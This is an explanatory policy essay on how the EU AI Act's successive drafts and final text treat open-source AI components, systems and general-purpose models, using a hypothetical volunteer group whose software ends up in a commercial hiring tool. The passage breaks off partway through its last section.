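# Should open-source AI components be exempt from EU AI Act obligations?

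## How the drafts treated open source, from 2021 to June 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places duties on suppliers of AI products in the EU. The final version also covers suppliers of the general-purpose models inside those products. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its own version in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its version in June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated a common text, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Kazeeva's *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (2026).

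Much of the software behind AI is open source, meaning it is published under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. GitHub, the largest platform for sharing such code, counted more than 22 million developers in Europe in its position paper *EU AI Act* (2022) and noted that they work together on every layer of AI software. Some of these developers earn nothing from the work and never learn who uses it. Lawmakers had to decide whether developers should have legal duties when someone else builds their work into a regulated product. Between 2021 and June 2023, the Commission, the Council and Parliament each gave a different answer.

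### Risk levels, components and providers

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by how they are used. Kazeeva lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. A system is high-risk if it is used in an area the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit, or as a safety component of a regulated product. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, write technical documentation, keep records, make human oversight possible, and achieve adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. Limited-risk systems are subject to disclosure rules. For instance, a chatbot's supplier must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

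An AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. The AI model is the trained core of that product, made up of an architecture and its weights (the numerical values that result from training). A component is any part used to build a system. Recital 103 of the final Act includes software, data, models, tools, services and processes among them.

Most duties fall on the provider. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) defined the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Giving software away therefore did not in itself exempt a developer. But the proposal counted a system as on the market only if it was supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so unpaid developers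 might fall outside the law. It set no such condition for putting a system into service, which covers supplying it directly to the user for first use.

One example helps compare the drafts. A group of volunteers publishes three components under open licences: a library that parses text, a small classifier that scores CVs, and a language model that can handle many tasks. A company builds all three into a hiring tool and sells it to employers. Under every draft, the tool is a high-risk AI system and the company is its provider, but the drafts differ in how they treat the volunteers.

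### The Commission's proposal of 2021

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) attached duties to AI systems and their uses and did not regulate components as such. The company would have been responsible for the whole hiring tool, including the parts it took from the volunteers, and the volunteers would have had no duties for the library or the language model. Open Future, a European digital-policy think tank, described this approach as neutral between open and closed development in its analysis *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems*.

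The classifier is a harder case because the Commission had drawn no clear line between a component and a small system. It defined an AI system broadly, as software that uses certain techniques and can generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A classifier that anyone can download and run on CVs arguably fits that definition by itself. Because its purpose is hiring, an authority might have treated the volunteers as providers of a high-risk system if they supplied it commercially.

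### The Council brings in general-purpose AI

An early Council draft stayed close to the Commission's proposal. Under its Article 52a, supplying general-purpose AI did not by itself bring anyone under the law. Whoever gave that AI a regulated purpose, or built it into a system with such a purpose, became the provider. The draft treated open-source and proprietary software the same way, so the law did not cover volunteers who only supplied general-purpose AI.

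On 13 May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, replaced the article with Articles 4a to 4c in a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). The change was meant to share duties more fairly between those who supply general-purpose AI and those who build high-risk systems with it. Article 3(1b) defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that its provider intends for "generally applicable functions" such as translation or speech recognition. The definition applied regardless of how the provider supplied the system, "including as open source software". Article 4a applied the duties even to a provider who supplied only "a pre-trained model" and left further training to the user, so a model on its own also counted as a system.

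Article 4b set a low threshold by covering general-purpose AI that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one, which probably includes any capable language model. The provider had to manage risks, govern the training data, draw up technical documentation, inform users, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also had to assess its own conformity, keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years, and cooperate with companies that built high-risk systems on its work.

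In the example, these duties would have applied to the volunteers once they placed their language model on the market, before any company had considered using it for hiring. The library and the classifier have narrow functions, so their treatment would have been the same as under the Commission's proposal.

France drafted exceptions to Article 4b. Article 4c exempted a provider who had, in good faith, excluded high-risk uses in the system's instructions. The exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse, and a provider who learned of misuse on the market had to act against it. Article 55a exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b altogether. It is doubtful that a loose group of volunteers counts as an "enterprise", so the people with the fewest resources could not be sure that this exception covered them.

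### Engler's case against regulating the release

In August 2022 Alex Engler, a research fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, criticized the Council's plan in a Brookings article, *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive*. Open Future later traced the whole discussion of open source in the Act to this article.

Engler started with the legal risks to contributors. Regulators in different member states might interpret the duties differently, which would make developers worry about compliance. And if a product built on an open model failed disastrously, the company behind it might try to shift the blame by suing the people who had published the model. Both risks would give developers a strong incentive not to publish. This was a forecast, and Engler cited no such lawsuit. The worry about lawsuits had some basis, though, because the Council of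 the EU left existing rules on compensation unchanged in the text it adopted later that year, and described the Act's requirements as a way to make those remedies more effective.

Engler also argued that if the law deterred the few groups building open models outside the large firms, those firms would have still more influence over how AI develops. Few institutions could afford to train a leading general-purpose model, which Engler said cost many millions of dollars. Large firms had published some of theirs, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, but would have less reason to do so as the models became more commercial. That left a handful of other efforts. The research collective EleutherAI had been building open language models since 2020, and a collaboration of more than 900 researchers, organised by Hugging Face, had just released BLOOM, which supports 46 human languages. The collaboration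 had used a French government supercomputer, which made BLOOM more exposed to EU rules than most.

Public research would suffer too. Outsiders had used open models to study bias, compare how reliably models write code, build benchmarks and measure AI's carbon emissions. Much of this is harder when a model is available only through an API, which lets users send data and receive responses but gives no access to the model itself. Engler did not expect the companies' own researchers to do this work instead, and noted that Timnit Gebru had lost her job at Google in a conflict over criticism of the company's language models.

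Engler proposed returning to the Commission's plan and regulating the risky use. A hiring tool would face the high-risk rules whatever model it contained, so imposing duties when a model is released would add little protection. Engler also thought the Council's exceptions would not help open-source developers. One covered AI used only for research and development, but these developers want people to use what they build. The exception for providers who ban and prevent misuse would not help them either, since nobody can monitor a model after strangers have downloaded it. Engler did not discuss the exception for small and medium-sized enterprises, which weakens the argument for start-ups, though not necessarily for volunteers.

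### Bender's objections

VentureBeat (2022) reported that Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, disputed the argument on Twitter. Engler explained there that the proposal was narrower than it had sounded, because it would exempt only the publishing of open models. The models would still be subject to the Act once somebody used them for something dangerous.

Bender's stronger objection was that only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly. In the example, the company that sells the hiring tool cannot reconstruct what the volunteers used to train the language model. Mozilla's *GPAI Brief* (2022) pointed out that under Article 28(1) of the Commission's proposal, whoever adapted a general-purpose model to a specific purpose would have to take on all the responsibilities of a provider. A rule based only on use would thus make the company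 responsible for facts it may be unable to find out.

Engler thought that even a well-documented model behind an API might be harder to use safely than an open one, because a company can inspect and test an open model far more thoroughly. But access to a model's weights does not replace a record of its training data. As a compromise, Bender suggested prohibiting commercial products built on poorly documented models, which would leave liability with the companies that sell them. Volunteers would have no legal duty, but they would have a reason to document their work if they wanted companies to use it.

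Bender also asked about private individuals who download a model such as the image generator Stable Diffusion and use it to flood online spaces with toxic content. No company sells a product in that case, so a rule about high-risk uses may not apply to anyone. Engler conceded that the Act did not really deal with this problem, but doubted that the Council's duties would do any better, since people can still misuse a well-built model that meets every requirement. His reply is fairly strong, because Article 4b required documentation and testing but did not limit who could download a model.

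In another, weaker reply, Engler told VentureBeat that the requirements would have little effect because developers could release their models outside the EU. If so, the requirements would also do little to discourage open-source development worldwide. The burden would fall mainly on groups tied to Europe, such as the one behind BLOOM.

### The search for a middle way

The Council of the EU kept open-source general-purpose AI in its text when it settled its position on 6 December 2022, which it announced in *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). But it postponed the duties until the Commission had adapted the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI through implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to do this. Until it did, open-source volunteers could not have known exactly what they would have to do.

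Open Future pointed out that none of the Council's exceptions covered open source as such. Developers might have used the exception for excluded uses by choosing a licence from the Open RAIL family, which makes a model widely available but forbids certain applications. Open Future questioned how anyone would enforce such terms. Such a licence is also not open source in the ordinary sense, because it forbids some uses.

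In September 2022, Parliament's legal affairs committee had instead proposed exempting open-source AI until somebody supplied it for payment, including payment for technical support, or used it for a high-risk purpose. Most of the burden would then pass to whoever had put it on the market. But many civil society organisations insisted that the Act could not protect people unless it imposed meaningful duties on general-purpose AI. Mozilla suggested exempting open-source releases that are not commercial services, provided that the developers publish the information companies need to comply. Open Future preferred this idea, which would have addressed Bender's point about documentation while sparing volunteers most of the other duties.

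### Parliament exempts components and excludes foundation models

KEI's *New EU AI legislation* reports that the European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. This was the first draft to contain an express exemption for open source. Article 2(5e) of the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) exempted "AI components provided under free and open-source licences" unless somebody supplied them "as part of a high-risk AI system" or as part of a system covered by the prohibitions or the disclosure duties.

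Parliament explained the exemption in three recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide the reading of an EU law but do not bind like its articles:

- Recital 12a gave the economic reason, citing research by the Commission that free and open-source software can contribute between €65 billion and €95 billion to the EU's GDP.
- Recital 12b stated that neither developing components collaboratively nor "making them available on open repositories" should count as placing them on the market or putting them into service. Signs of commercial activity included charging a price (except between microenterprises), selling technical support, earning money from other services through a software platform, and using personal data for reasons other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.
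- Recital 12c freed developers of open components from duties towards the companies that use them. It encouraged them to publish model cards and data cards, short documents that describe a model or a dataset.

Recital 12c mattered because Parliament was tightening the rules for suppliers at the same time. Its April *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023) required the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components to sign a written agreement, which volunteers could hardly do with every company that downloaded their code.

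In the example, the library is now expressly exempt. The classifier is probably exempt too, if the volunteers offer it as a component and do not make money from it. The company, which supplies both as part of a hiring tool, remains responsible for the whole tool.

The language model fares differently. Parliament ended Article 2(5e) with a further sentence: "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models". It defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks, in the wording that Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) reproduced. As Open Future's *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee* had noted of the committee version, open-source models of this kind would have to meet the same obligations as all others. Article 28b confirmed it,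 since its duties applied even to a model "provided under free and open source licences". Before making a foundation model available on the market or putting it into service, the provider had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks on their sources and possible biases;
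- achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and test for them with the help of independent experts;
- reduce energy use and waste, once the relevant standards existed, and make consumption measurable;
- write extensive technical documentation and clear instructions for companies further down the chain, and keep the documentation available for ten years;
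- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, also had to meet the disclosure rule for systems that interact with people, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Article 28b was in one respect harsher on the volunteers than the Council's text. It applied to every foundation model, whereas the Council had tied its duties to possible high-risk use and let a provider avoid them by excluding such use in good faith. Parliament had accepted Engler's argument for ordinary components but rejected it for the kind of model Engler had written about. It had also gone well beyond the documentation that Bender and Mozilla wanted by requiring independent experts and a quality management system.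 A volunteer group can describe its training data at modest cost, but these additional requirements take money and staff.

Article 28b's duties applied only when a provider made a model available on the market or put it into service, and Recital 12b suggested that posting a component on an open repository did neither. If a foundation model counted as a component for this purpose, a non-commercial release might have escaped the duties. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, a submission from the company behind Stable Diffusion, pointed out that the binding articles did not support this reading, because Article 2 denied foundation models the exemption and "putting into service" included any provision of a model to a deployer. Stability AI had an obvious interest in a broader exemption, but the recital and the articles did not match. EleutherAI's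 *Supporting OS in the AI Act*, a coalition paper from July 2023, asked lawmakers to clarify the status of public repositories.

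## The 2023 negotiations: the arguments for and against an exemption

After Parliament's vote in June 2023, the law went into the trilogue, the private negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text. Parliament and the Council had both proposed duties for developers of general-purpose models, open or closed. Two disputes followed, and people often confused them. In the first, open-source developers wanted rules that a volunteer project could meet. In the second, some governments and start-ups wanted no binding rules for models, which would have helped both open and closed developers.

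### The coalition paper of July 2023

On 26 July 2023 six organisations published a joint position, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The other five were GitHub, Open Future, Hugging Face (which runs a leading platform for sharing models), Creative Commons (known for its standard licences for creative work) and LAION (a non-profit that releases large training datasets). They made five recommendations:

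1. Define "AI component", a term that Parliament had used without a definition.
2. State clearly that developers do not come under the Act by building open-source components together and posting them in public repositories.
3. Keep the AI Office that Parliament had proposed, and have it work with open-source developers.
4. Allow limited testing in real-world conditions under the exemption for research. Parliament had excluded such testing, which might have ruled out the public demos that help developers find a model's faults.
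5. Set proportionate requirements for foundation models.

The fifth recommendation concerned Article 28b, Parliament's list of duties for foundation models. The coalition considered the quality management system the biggest obstacle for volunteers. Such a system normally starts from a finished product, whose purpose determines the standards, and needs staff who know both the law and the technology. Authorities might also read the duty to involve independent experts as a requirement to hire outside auditors, which the coalition thought costly and, for many models, unnecessary. Open projects usually cannot measure their energy use accurately, because only the operator of a computing cluster can do so and they rarely control the clusters they train on. It was also unclear who in a loose group would have to keep documentation for ten years, and EleutherAI itself had worked for nearly three years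 before it became a legal entity.

Some of these obstacles were easier to remove than others. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, later suggested that developers who did not know their energy use could instead name the hardware's operator and location. A public repository could store documents for ten years, but an informal group would still lack the staff for a quality management system.

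The coalition proposed two tiers of obligations. The first would apply to every foundation model that a developer put into service or made available on the market, and would cover risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and the special rules for generative AI (points 2(a), 2(b), 2(e) and 4 of Article 28b). The remaining duties would apply only to models that developers deployed commercially or that exceeded a threshold set by the AI Office. The volunteers who publish a language model in the earlier example would have to document it and assess its risks, but would not need a quality management system.

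The coalition kept point 2(a) in its baseline, even though that point contained the duty to involve independent experts, which the coalition had just called a problem. The second recommendation also left open whether the baseline would apply to a model that volunteers merely posted in a repository.

Still, the coalition did not ask for a blanket exemption for models. Open Future announced the paper in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), which explicitly ruled one out. Creative Commons, another signatory, acknowledged in its own announcement of the same title that open-source AI can make harmful uses available to more people.

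### France, Germany and Italy propose codes of conduct

Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, looked for a compromise. Its October plan had three tiers, with transparency rules for all foundation models and further duties for "very capable" ones, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). Open Future wrote in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) that by mid-November Spain's text contained key elements of the coalition's approach.

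Then the talks stalled. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that France and Germany wanted to withdraw the planned rules for foundation models because they thought the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said the law's chances of passing had looked like 10% at best.

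On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They therefore wanted the Act to regulate systems, and model developers to follow codes of conduct. The only mandatory element would be a model card for each foundation model, explaining how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The card could include the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

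A governance body could check the cards, but nobody would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could introduce sanctions after an impact assessment. The three governments also rejected dividing foundation models into two tiers.

They did not mention open source. Their plan would have relieved volunteers of almost everything in Article 28b, but also large companies selling access to closed models. Open-source developers would have gained no advantage over their biggest competitors and would have lost information about those competitors' models.

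That may help explain why Open Future, a member of the July coalition, opposed the plan. It called "mandatory self-regulation" a contradiction in terms and predicted that even the richest companies would avoid the cost of transparency unless the law required it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, added in *Protect the EU AI Act* that model cards were already common and depended on developers' assessments of their own work. AI4People's open letter *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) accused the three governments of representing non-European interests.

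### What the start-ups asked for

Mistral had its own reasons to defend openness, since it publishes models whose weights anyone can download. But its main argument in 2023 applied to all models, open or closed. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). Mensch compared a model to the programming language C. People can use C to write malware, but governments ban the malware rather than the language.

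Mensch had made a similar point in October, as reported in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He argued that whoever makes an application should be responsible for its safety, though companies like Mistral should supply tools for this. A company with a closed model could make the same argument. Mensch argued for openness separately, telling TIME, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models."

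The German start-up Aleph Alpha also wanted the law to regulate applications and not models, according to lobbying papers described by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which monitors corporate lobbying. The group counted 12 meetings between the company and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. It also found that Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, had helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

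Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two start-ups had "tipped the scales". The meetings show that the start-ups had unusual access, and the governments' paper closely matched what they wanted. This does not prove that the lobbying caused the match, since both governments already wanted European companies to catch up with American ones.

Other business groups had different priorities:

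- France Digitale's *For an AI Act promoting responsible AI Innovation in Europe* (2023), a statement with other start-up and AI associations, called for a balance between protecting users and keeping start-ups able to compete.
- DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association for the technology industry, objected that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact".
- The German AI Association (2023) wanted model developers and their customers to share the burden, because the companies that deploy models are often small.
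- The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology businesses, supported requirements for foundation models, according to Stanford CRFM.

Small companies that built models wanted fewer duties, while many that bought or adapted models wanted the builders to take on more of them.

The Polish Confederation Lewiatan, a business group, made the clearest demand for an open-source exemption. Its *AI Act Trilogue Recommendations* (2023) proposed extending Parliament's exemption for components to open-source foundation models, so that the Act would treat technologies neutrally. Law and Krier (2023), two Google DeepMind researchers, also argued in *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act* for treating open-source foundation models differently from other foundation models.

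Mistral's position has since softened, though not consistently. In March, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Mensch considered the Act premature and too focused on technology, but workable. In July, Mistral supported a call for a two-year pause, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). By the end of that month, it had also announced it would sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and Aleph Alpha had committed to it too, as MLex reported in *Aleph Alpha signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

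### Capability or licence

Safety advocates thought the obligations attached to a model should depend on what it can do, whatever its licence. In *FLI Position Paper*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel and Uuk (2023) wanted the definition of general-purpose AI to cover open-source releases, as the Council did. They also wanted outside bodies to assess these systems before they reached the market.

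*Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed sorting models into tiers by how general their capabilities are. Regulators could estimate generality from the computing power used in training. The organisation counted about ten providers in the strictest tier.

*RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), published by the science-policy organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, addressed open source most directly. It suggested special rules for "frontier models", starting with those trained on more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of training compute), a level only seven models then exceeded. Open frontier models would get no exemption, but smaller open models could, because they help outsiders find faults, advance safety research and spread influence more widely.

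The coalition accepted that some models needed more scrutiny, but it put more weight on how developers deployed them. It described open foundation models as research artifacts that people adapt before using them in products, whereas commercial services offer finished models to potentially millions of users. The two sides were close on small open models, where Bas was arguably more lenient than the coalition, whose baseline covered every foundation model put into service.

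The two sides disagreed about highly capable models that developers give away without deploying them commercially. Few volunteer groups could have trained such a model in 2023. Brakel and Uuk defended strict duties partly by arguing that the original developers were almost exclusively large multinational companies, which could afford to comply. That argument does not apply to a group like EleutherAI, but Brakel and Uuk's definition made no exception for such groups.

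### Losing control after release

A company that offers a model through an API can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Brakel and Uuk wanted providers to check who their customers were and, if necessary, to restrict or withdraw access. As Engler had pointed out, no one can do this once others have downloaded the weights. Bas concluded that developers of open frontier models must be especially confident that the models are safe before releasing them, so evaluations and risk assessments matter more for them than for other developers.

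The coalition replied that access helps outsiders find the causes of a system's faults. Lensa, an app that turned personal photos into illustrations, produced sexualised images of women. It used the open model Stable Diffusion, whose training data LAION had published. A reporter could therefore search the data and find images that made such results more likely. Closed systems show similar biases, but few outsiders can trace the causes.

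The example is a good argument for publishing training data, but it is less convincing as a reply to Bas, because finding a fault does not remove it from copies already in circulation. Better research may justify leaving faulty copies of a biased image generator in circulation, but it would not justify doing so with a model that could help someone build a weapon. Bas tried to separate these two kinds of model with the threshold.

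Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further, which can weaken the safeguards its developer built in. Bas therefore wanted evaluators to consider what a model might do after such changes. Bas acknowledged that users can get around the restrictions on closed models too, with carefully worded prompts. But a company can respond by updating a closed model or blocking an account.

Mensch answered that the safeguards should go in the application. This works if a company builds the application and wants it to be safe, but it doesn't stop a person who runs the model privately to cause harm. Bender had found the same gap in Engler's proposal a year earlier.

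### Faults that small companies cannot repair

The Future of Life Institute argued that some faults begin in the model, so that a model trained on biased data will produce more discriminatory results whatever the company using it does. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that wanted to keep rules for foundation models in the Act, compared checking only applications to inspecting the rooms of a building while ignoring its overall design.

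Muller and Rebrean, in *AIA Trilogue Topics*, applied the argument to Parliament's exemption for components. A company that builds a high-risk system on an exempt dataset must still meet the Act's standards, and may need great effort to do so or fail altogether. They thought this might make open components less attractive to businesses, so the exemption could hurt the developers it was meant to help.

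GitHub's chief legal officer, Shelley McKinley, defended that division of labour in Fortune (2023), arguing that the company that puts open components into an application should be responsible for compliance. Bender's objection to Engler applies here too, because that company cannot reconstruct missing information about the training data.

Later evidence supports the safety advocates on this point. In interviews for the policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), companies with high-risk systems reported extra difficulty getting the information they needed to comply with the Act, particularly when they worked with open-source models. Interviews cannot show how common the problem is. The finding supports requiring documentation, which the coalition accepted in 2023, but not necessarily requiring auditors or quality management systems.

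### Loopholes and competition

Bas warned that large companies might use an open-source exemption to escape their duties, and Muller and Rebrean explained how this could happen. Open-source AI had no agreed definition, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, had only begun to work on one in June 2023. A company could therefore call a model open source without giving users the usual freedoms. Muller and Rebrean wanted a strict definition, a separate decision on each duty, and a way for authorities to intervene if an exempt component became too dangerous.

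The coalition's plan offered some protection, because a company that deployed its model commercially would face all the duties even under an open licence. But a large company can give a model away and profit from it indirectly, for instance by drawing customers to its other services. The plan would have covered such a company only if lawmakers defined commercial activity broadly or set the threshold low enough.

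Like Engler, the coalition feared that strict rules would strengthen the large companies. Brakel and Uuk replied that Europe's place in AI would depend on investment in computing power, data and talent rather than on regulation. They noted that OpenAI alone had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the United Kingdom. Their argument is plausible for companies trying to match OpenAI, but it hardly applies to volunteers, who may get computing time through research grants and still have no money for a compliance department.

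The argument about competition has since become an argument about Europe's independence. In November 2025 the Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* (2025) urged the French, German and EU leaders to use open source as a means to digital sovereignty. This is a reason to support open-source AI, but public funding could support it just as well as an exemption could.

### The search for a deal

By the end of November 2023, several groups were looking for a position between Parliament's and that of the three governments. The Mozilla Foundation proposed tiered duties for model developers, with waivers in justified cases. Under its proposal, a small company or research non-profit that released an advanced open-source language model could apply to have certain duties lifted.

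On 1 December Stanford CRFM proposed detailed disclosure rules for all foundation models and stricter duties for those with a large impact on society. Students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups could be exempt. CRFM judged most of the disclosures cheap because developers already recorded the information, and it asked companies that complained about costs to say which items were too expensive. Its cost estimate left out legal staff, a significant omission for groups that don't have any.

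The centre also answered the objection that nobody can track how widely people use an open model. Companies could declare which foundation models their products depend on, much as scientific papers cite earlier work. Regulators could then count the products without asking the volunteers to monitor anyone.

A later estimate suggested that commercial developers could afford more than disclosure. An article in Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, estimated that compliance would add roughly 1% to the development costs of models below the level of GPT-4, and argued that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could bear this.

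On 8 December 2023, after about 36 hours of talks, Parliament and the member states agreed on binding transparency rules for general-purpose models and further duties for the most powerful ones. VentureBeat reported that the deal gave open-source models broad exemptions unless they posed a systemic risk.

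## What the final Act exempts and where the exemptions stop

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists four open-source exemptions in the final Act: Article 25(4) for components, Article 2(12) for AI systems, and Articles 53(2) and 54(6) for general-purpose AI models. Each lifts different duties, so a volunteer who releases two files under the same open licence may be exempt from nearly all duties for one and very few for the other.

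The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, has since amended the Act, postponing several deadlines and changing many other provisions. It left Articles 2(12), 53 and 54 unchanged but reworded Article 25(4), which matters to people who publish models.

### Components

Article 25(4) keeps Parliament's idea that a company selling a high-risk system needs help from its suppliers. The company and each supplier must set out, "by written agreement", the information, technical access and other assistance the company needs in order to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that the rule covers suppliers of inputs as well as operators of high-risk systems.

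The current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page exempts openly licensed tools, services, processes and components from the paragraph's requirements if the developer makes them public, but it does not exempt general-purpose models. *Recital 89*, also on the Commission's site, encourages but does not require these developers to document their work with model cards and data sheets. The volunteers therefore owe the hiring-tool company nothing under the paragraph for their text-parsing library.

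The exemption for their CV-scoring classifier has been less certain since the 2026 amendment, which added "AI model" next to "components" in the list of things a supplier may have to sign an agreement about, but not in the sentence on open source. Someone could argue that a model is therefore no longer a component and no longer exempt. The better reading is that narrow models remain exempt, because excluding general-purpose models from the exempt components would be unnecessary if no model counted as a component. *Recital 103* also counts models among the components.

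The language model is general-purpose, so the exemption does not cover it. Read literally, Article 25(4) requires the volunteers to make a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on their model, although they cannot know who has downloaded it. A standard document published with the model might be enough, but this is unclear from the article. The article does not limit the duty to commercial activity. The amendment also allows fines when "providers and operators" breach the paragraph. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, which would be a good place to resolve the problem.

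### Systems

Article 2(12) exempts "AI systems released under free and open-source licences" from the Act, with exceptions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that a system loses the exemption if someone places it on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or as one that falls under the prohibitions in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50.

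Providers of the systems that remain exempt, such as open-source spam filters, would have few duties even without the exemption. It mainly spares them Article 4, which requires measures to support AI literacy among staff. The law firm Orrick's guide, *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls the exception "surprisingly limited".

Article 50 covers much of what open-source developers now build. Besides the disclosure rule for chatbots, it requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. The hiring tool instead falls outside the exemption because it is high-risk, so the company would owe the full set of high-risk duties even if it published the whole tool under an open licence.

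The 2026 amendment also added two prohibitions to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Providers may not supply a system intended for either purpose. They also may not supply one that lacks reasonable safeguards if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

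A developer who has published an image generator's weights cannot block abusive users. Recital 12 of the amending regulation therefore makes the assessment of corrective measures depend on how the provider released the system, "such as open-source releases". Open-source providers must still put safeguards in place before release, for example by cleaning the training data. Those safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". The regulation does not define "significant technical modification", though much will depend on whether it includes retraining a model to remove its safeguards.

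The new rules only partly resolve Bender's question about private individuals who misuse an image generator. The Act now prohibits using an AI system to make such material, but Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities from deployers' obligations. Criminal law may still apply to them.

### General-purpose models

Article 53(1) places four duties on providers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

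- keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
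- publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the duties to prepare technical documentation and to give information to companies that build the model into their AI systems. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. On the same conditions, Article 54(6) exempts providers outside the EU from appointing an authorised representative, a person or organisation in the EU that keeps documents and deals with regulators for them.

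Providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary, because an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set" or show how the developer complied with copyright law (European Commission, *Recital 104*). They must also cooperate with the authorities.

The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. Lawmakers thus accepted Bas's principle that the most capable open models should get no exemption, though Bas had suggested a lower threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

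The volunteers are far below that level. If they place their language model on the market, their obligations are much lighter than they would have been under Parliament's Article 28b. The table shows their obligations for each item, assuming they publish every item free of charge under an open licence.

| What the volunteers publish | What they owe |
|---|---|
| Text-parsing library | Nothing |
| CV-scoring classifier, as a component | Probably nothing |
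| CV-scoring classifier, as a working system | All high-risk duties, if they place it on the market or put it into service for hiring |
| Language model | Copyright policy, training-data summary and cooperation with authorities, if they place it on the market; on a literal reading, also a written agreement with the company |

The company owes all the high-risk duties for the finished hiring tool, whichever parts it took from the volunteers.

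### The free CV-scoring classifier

If the volunteers add a simple web page to the classifier so that an employer can upload CVs and receive scores, they have arguably built an AI system for hiring. Their duties then depend on whether they have placed it on the market or put it into service.

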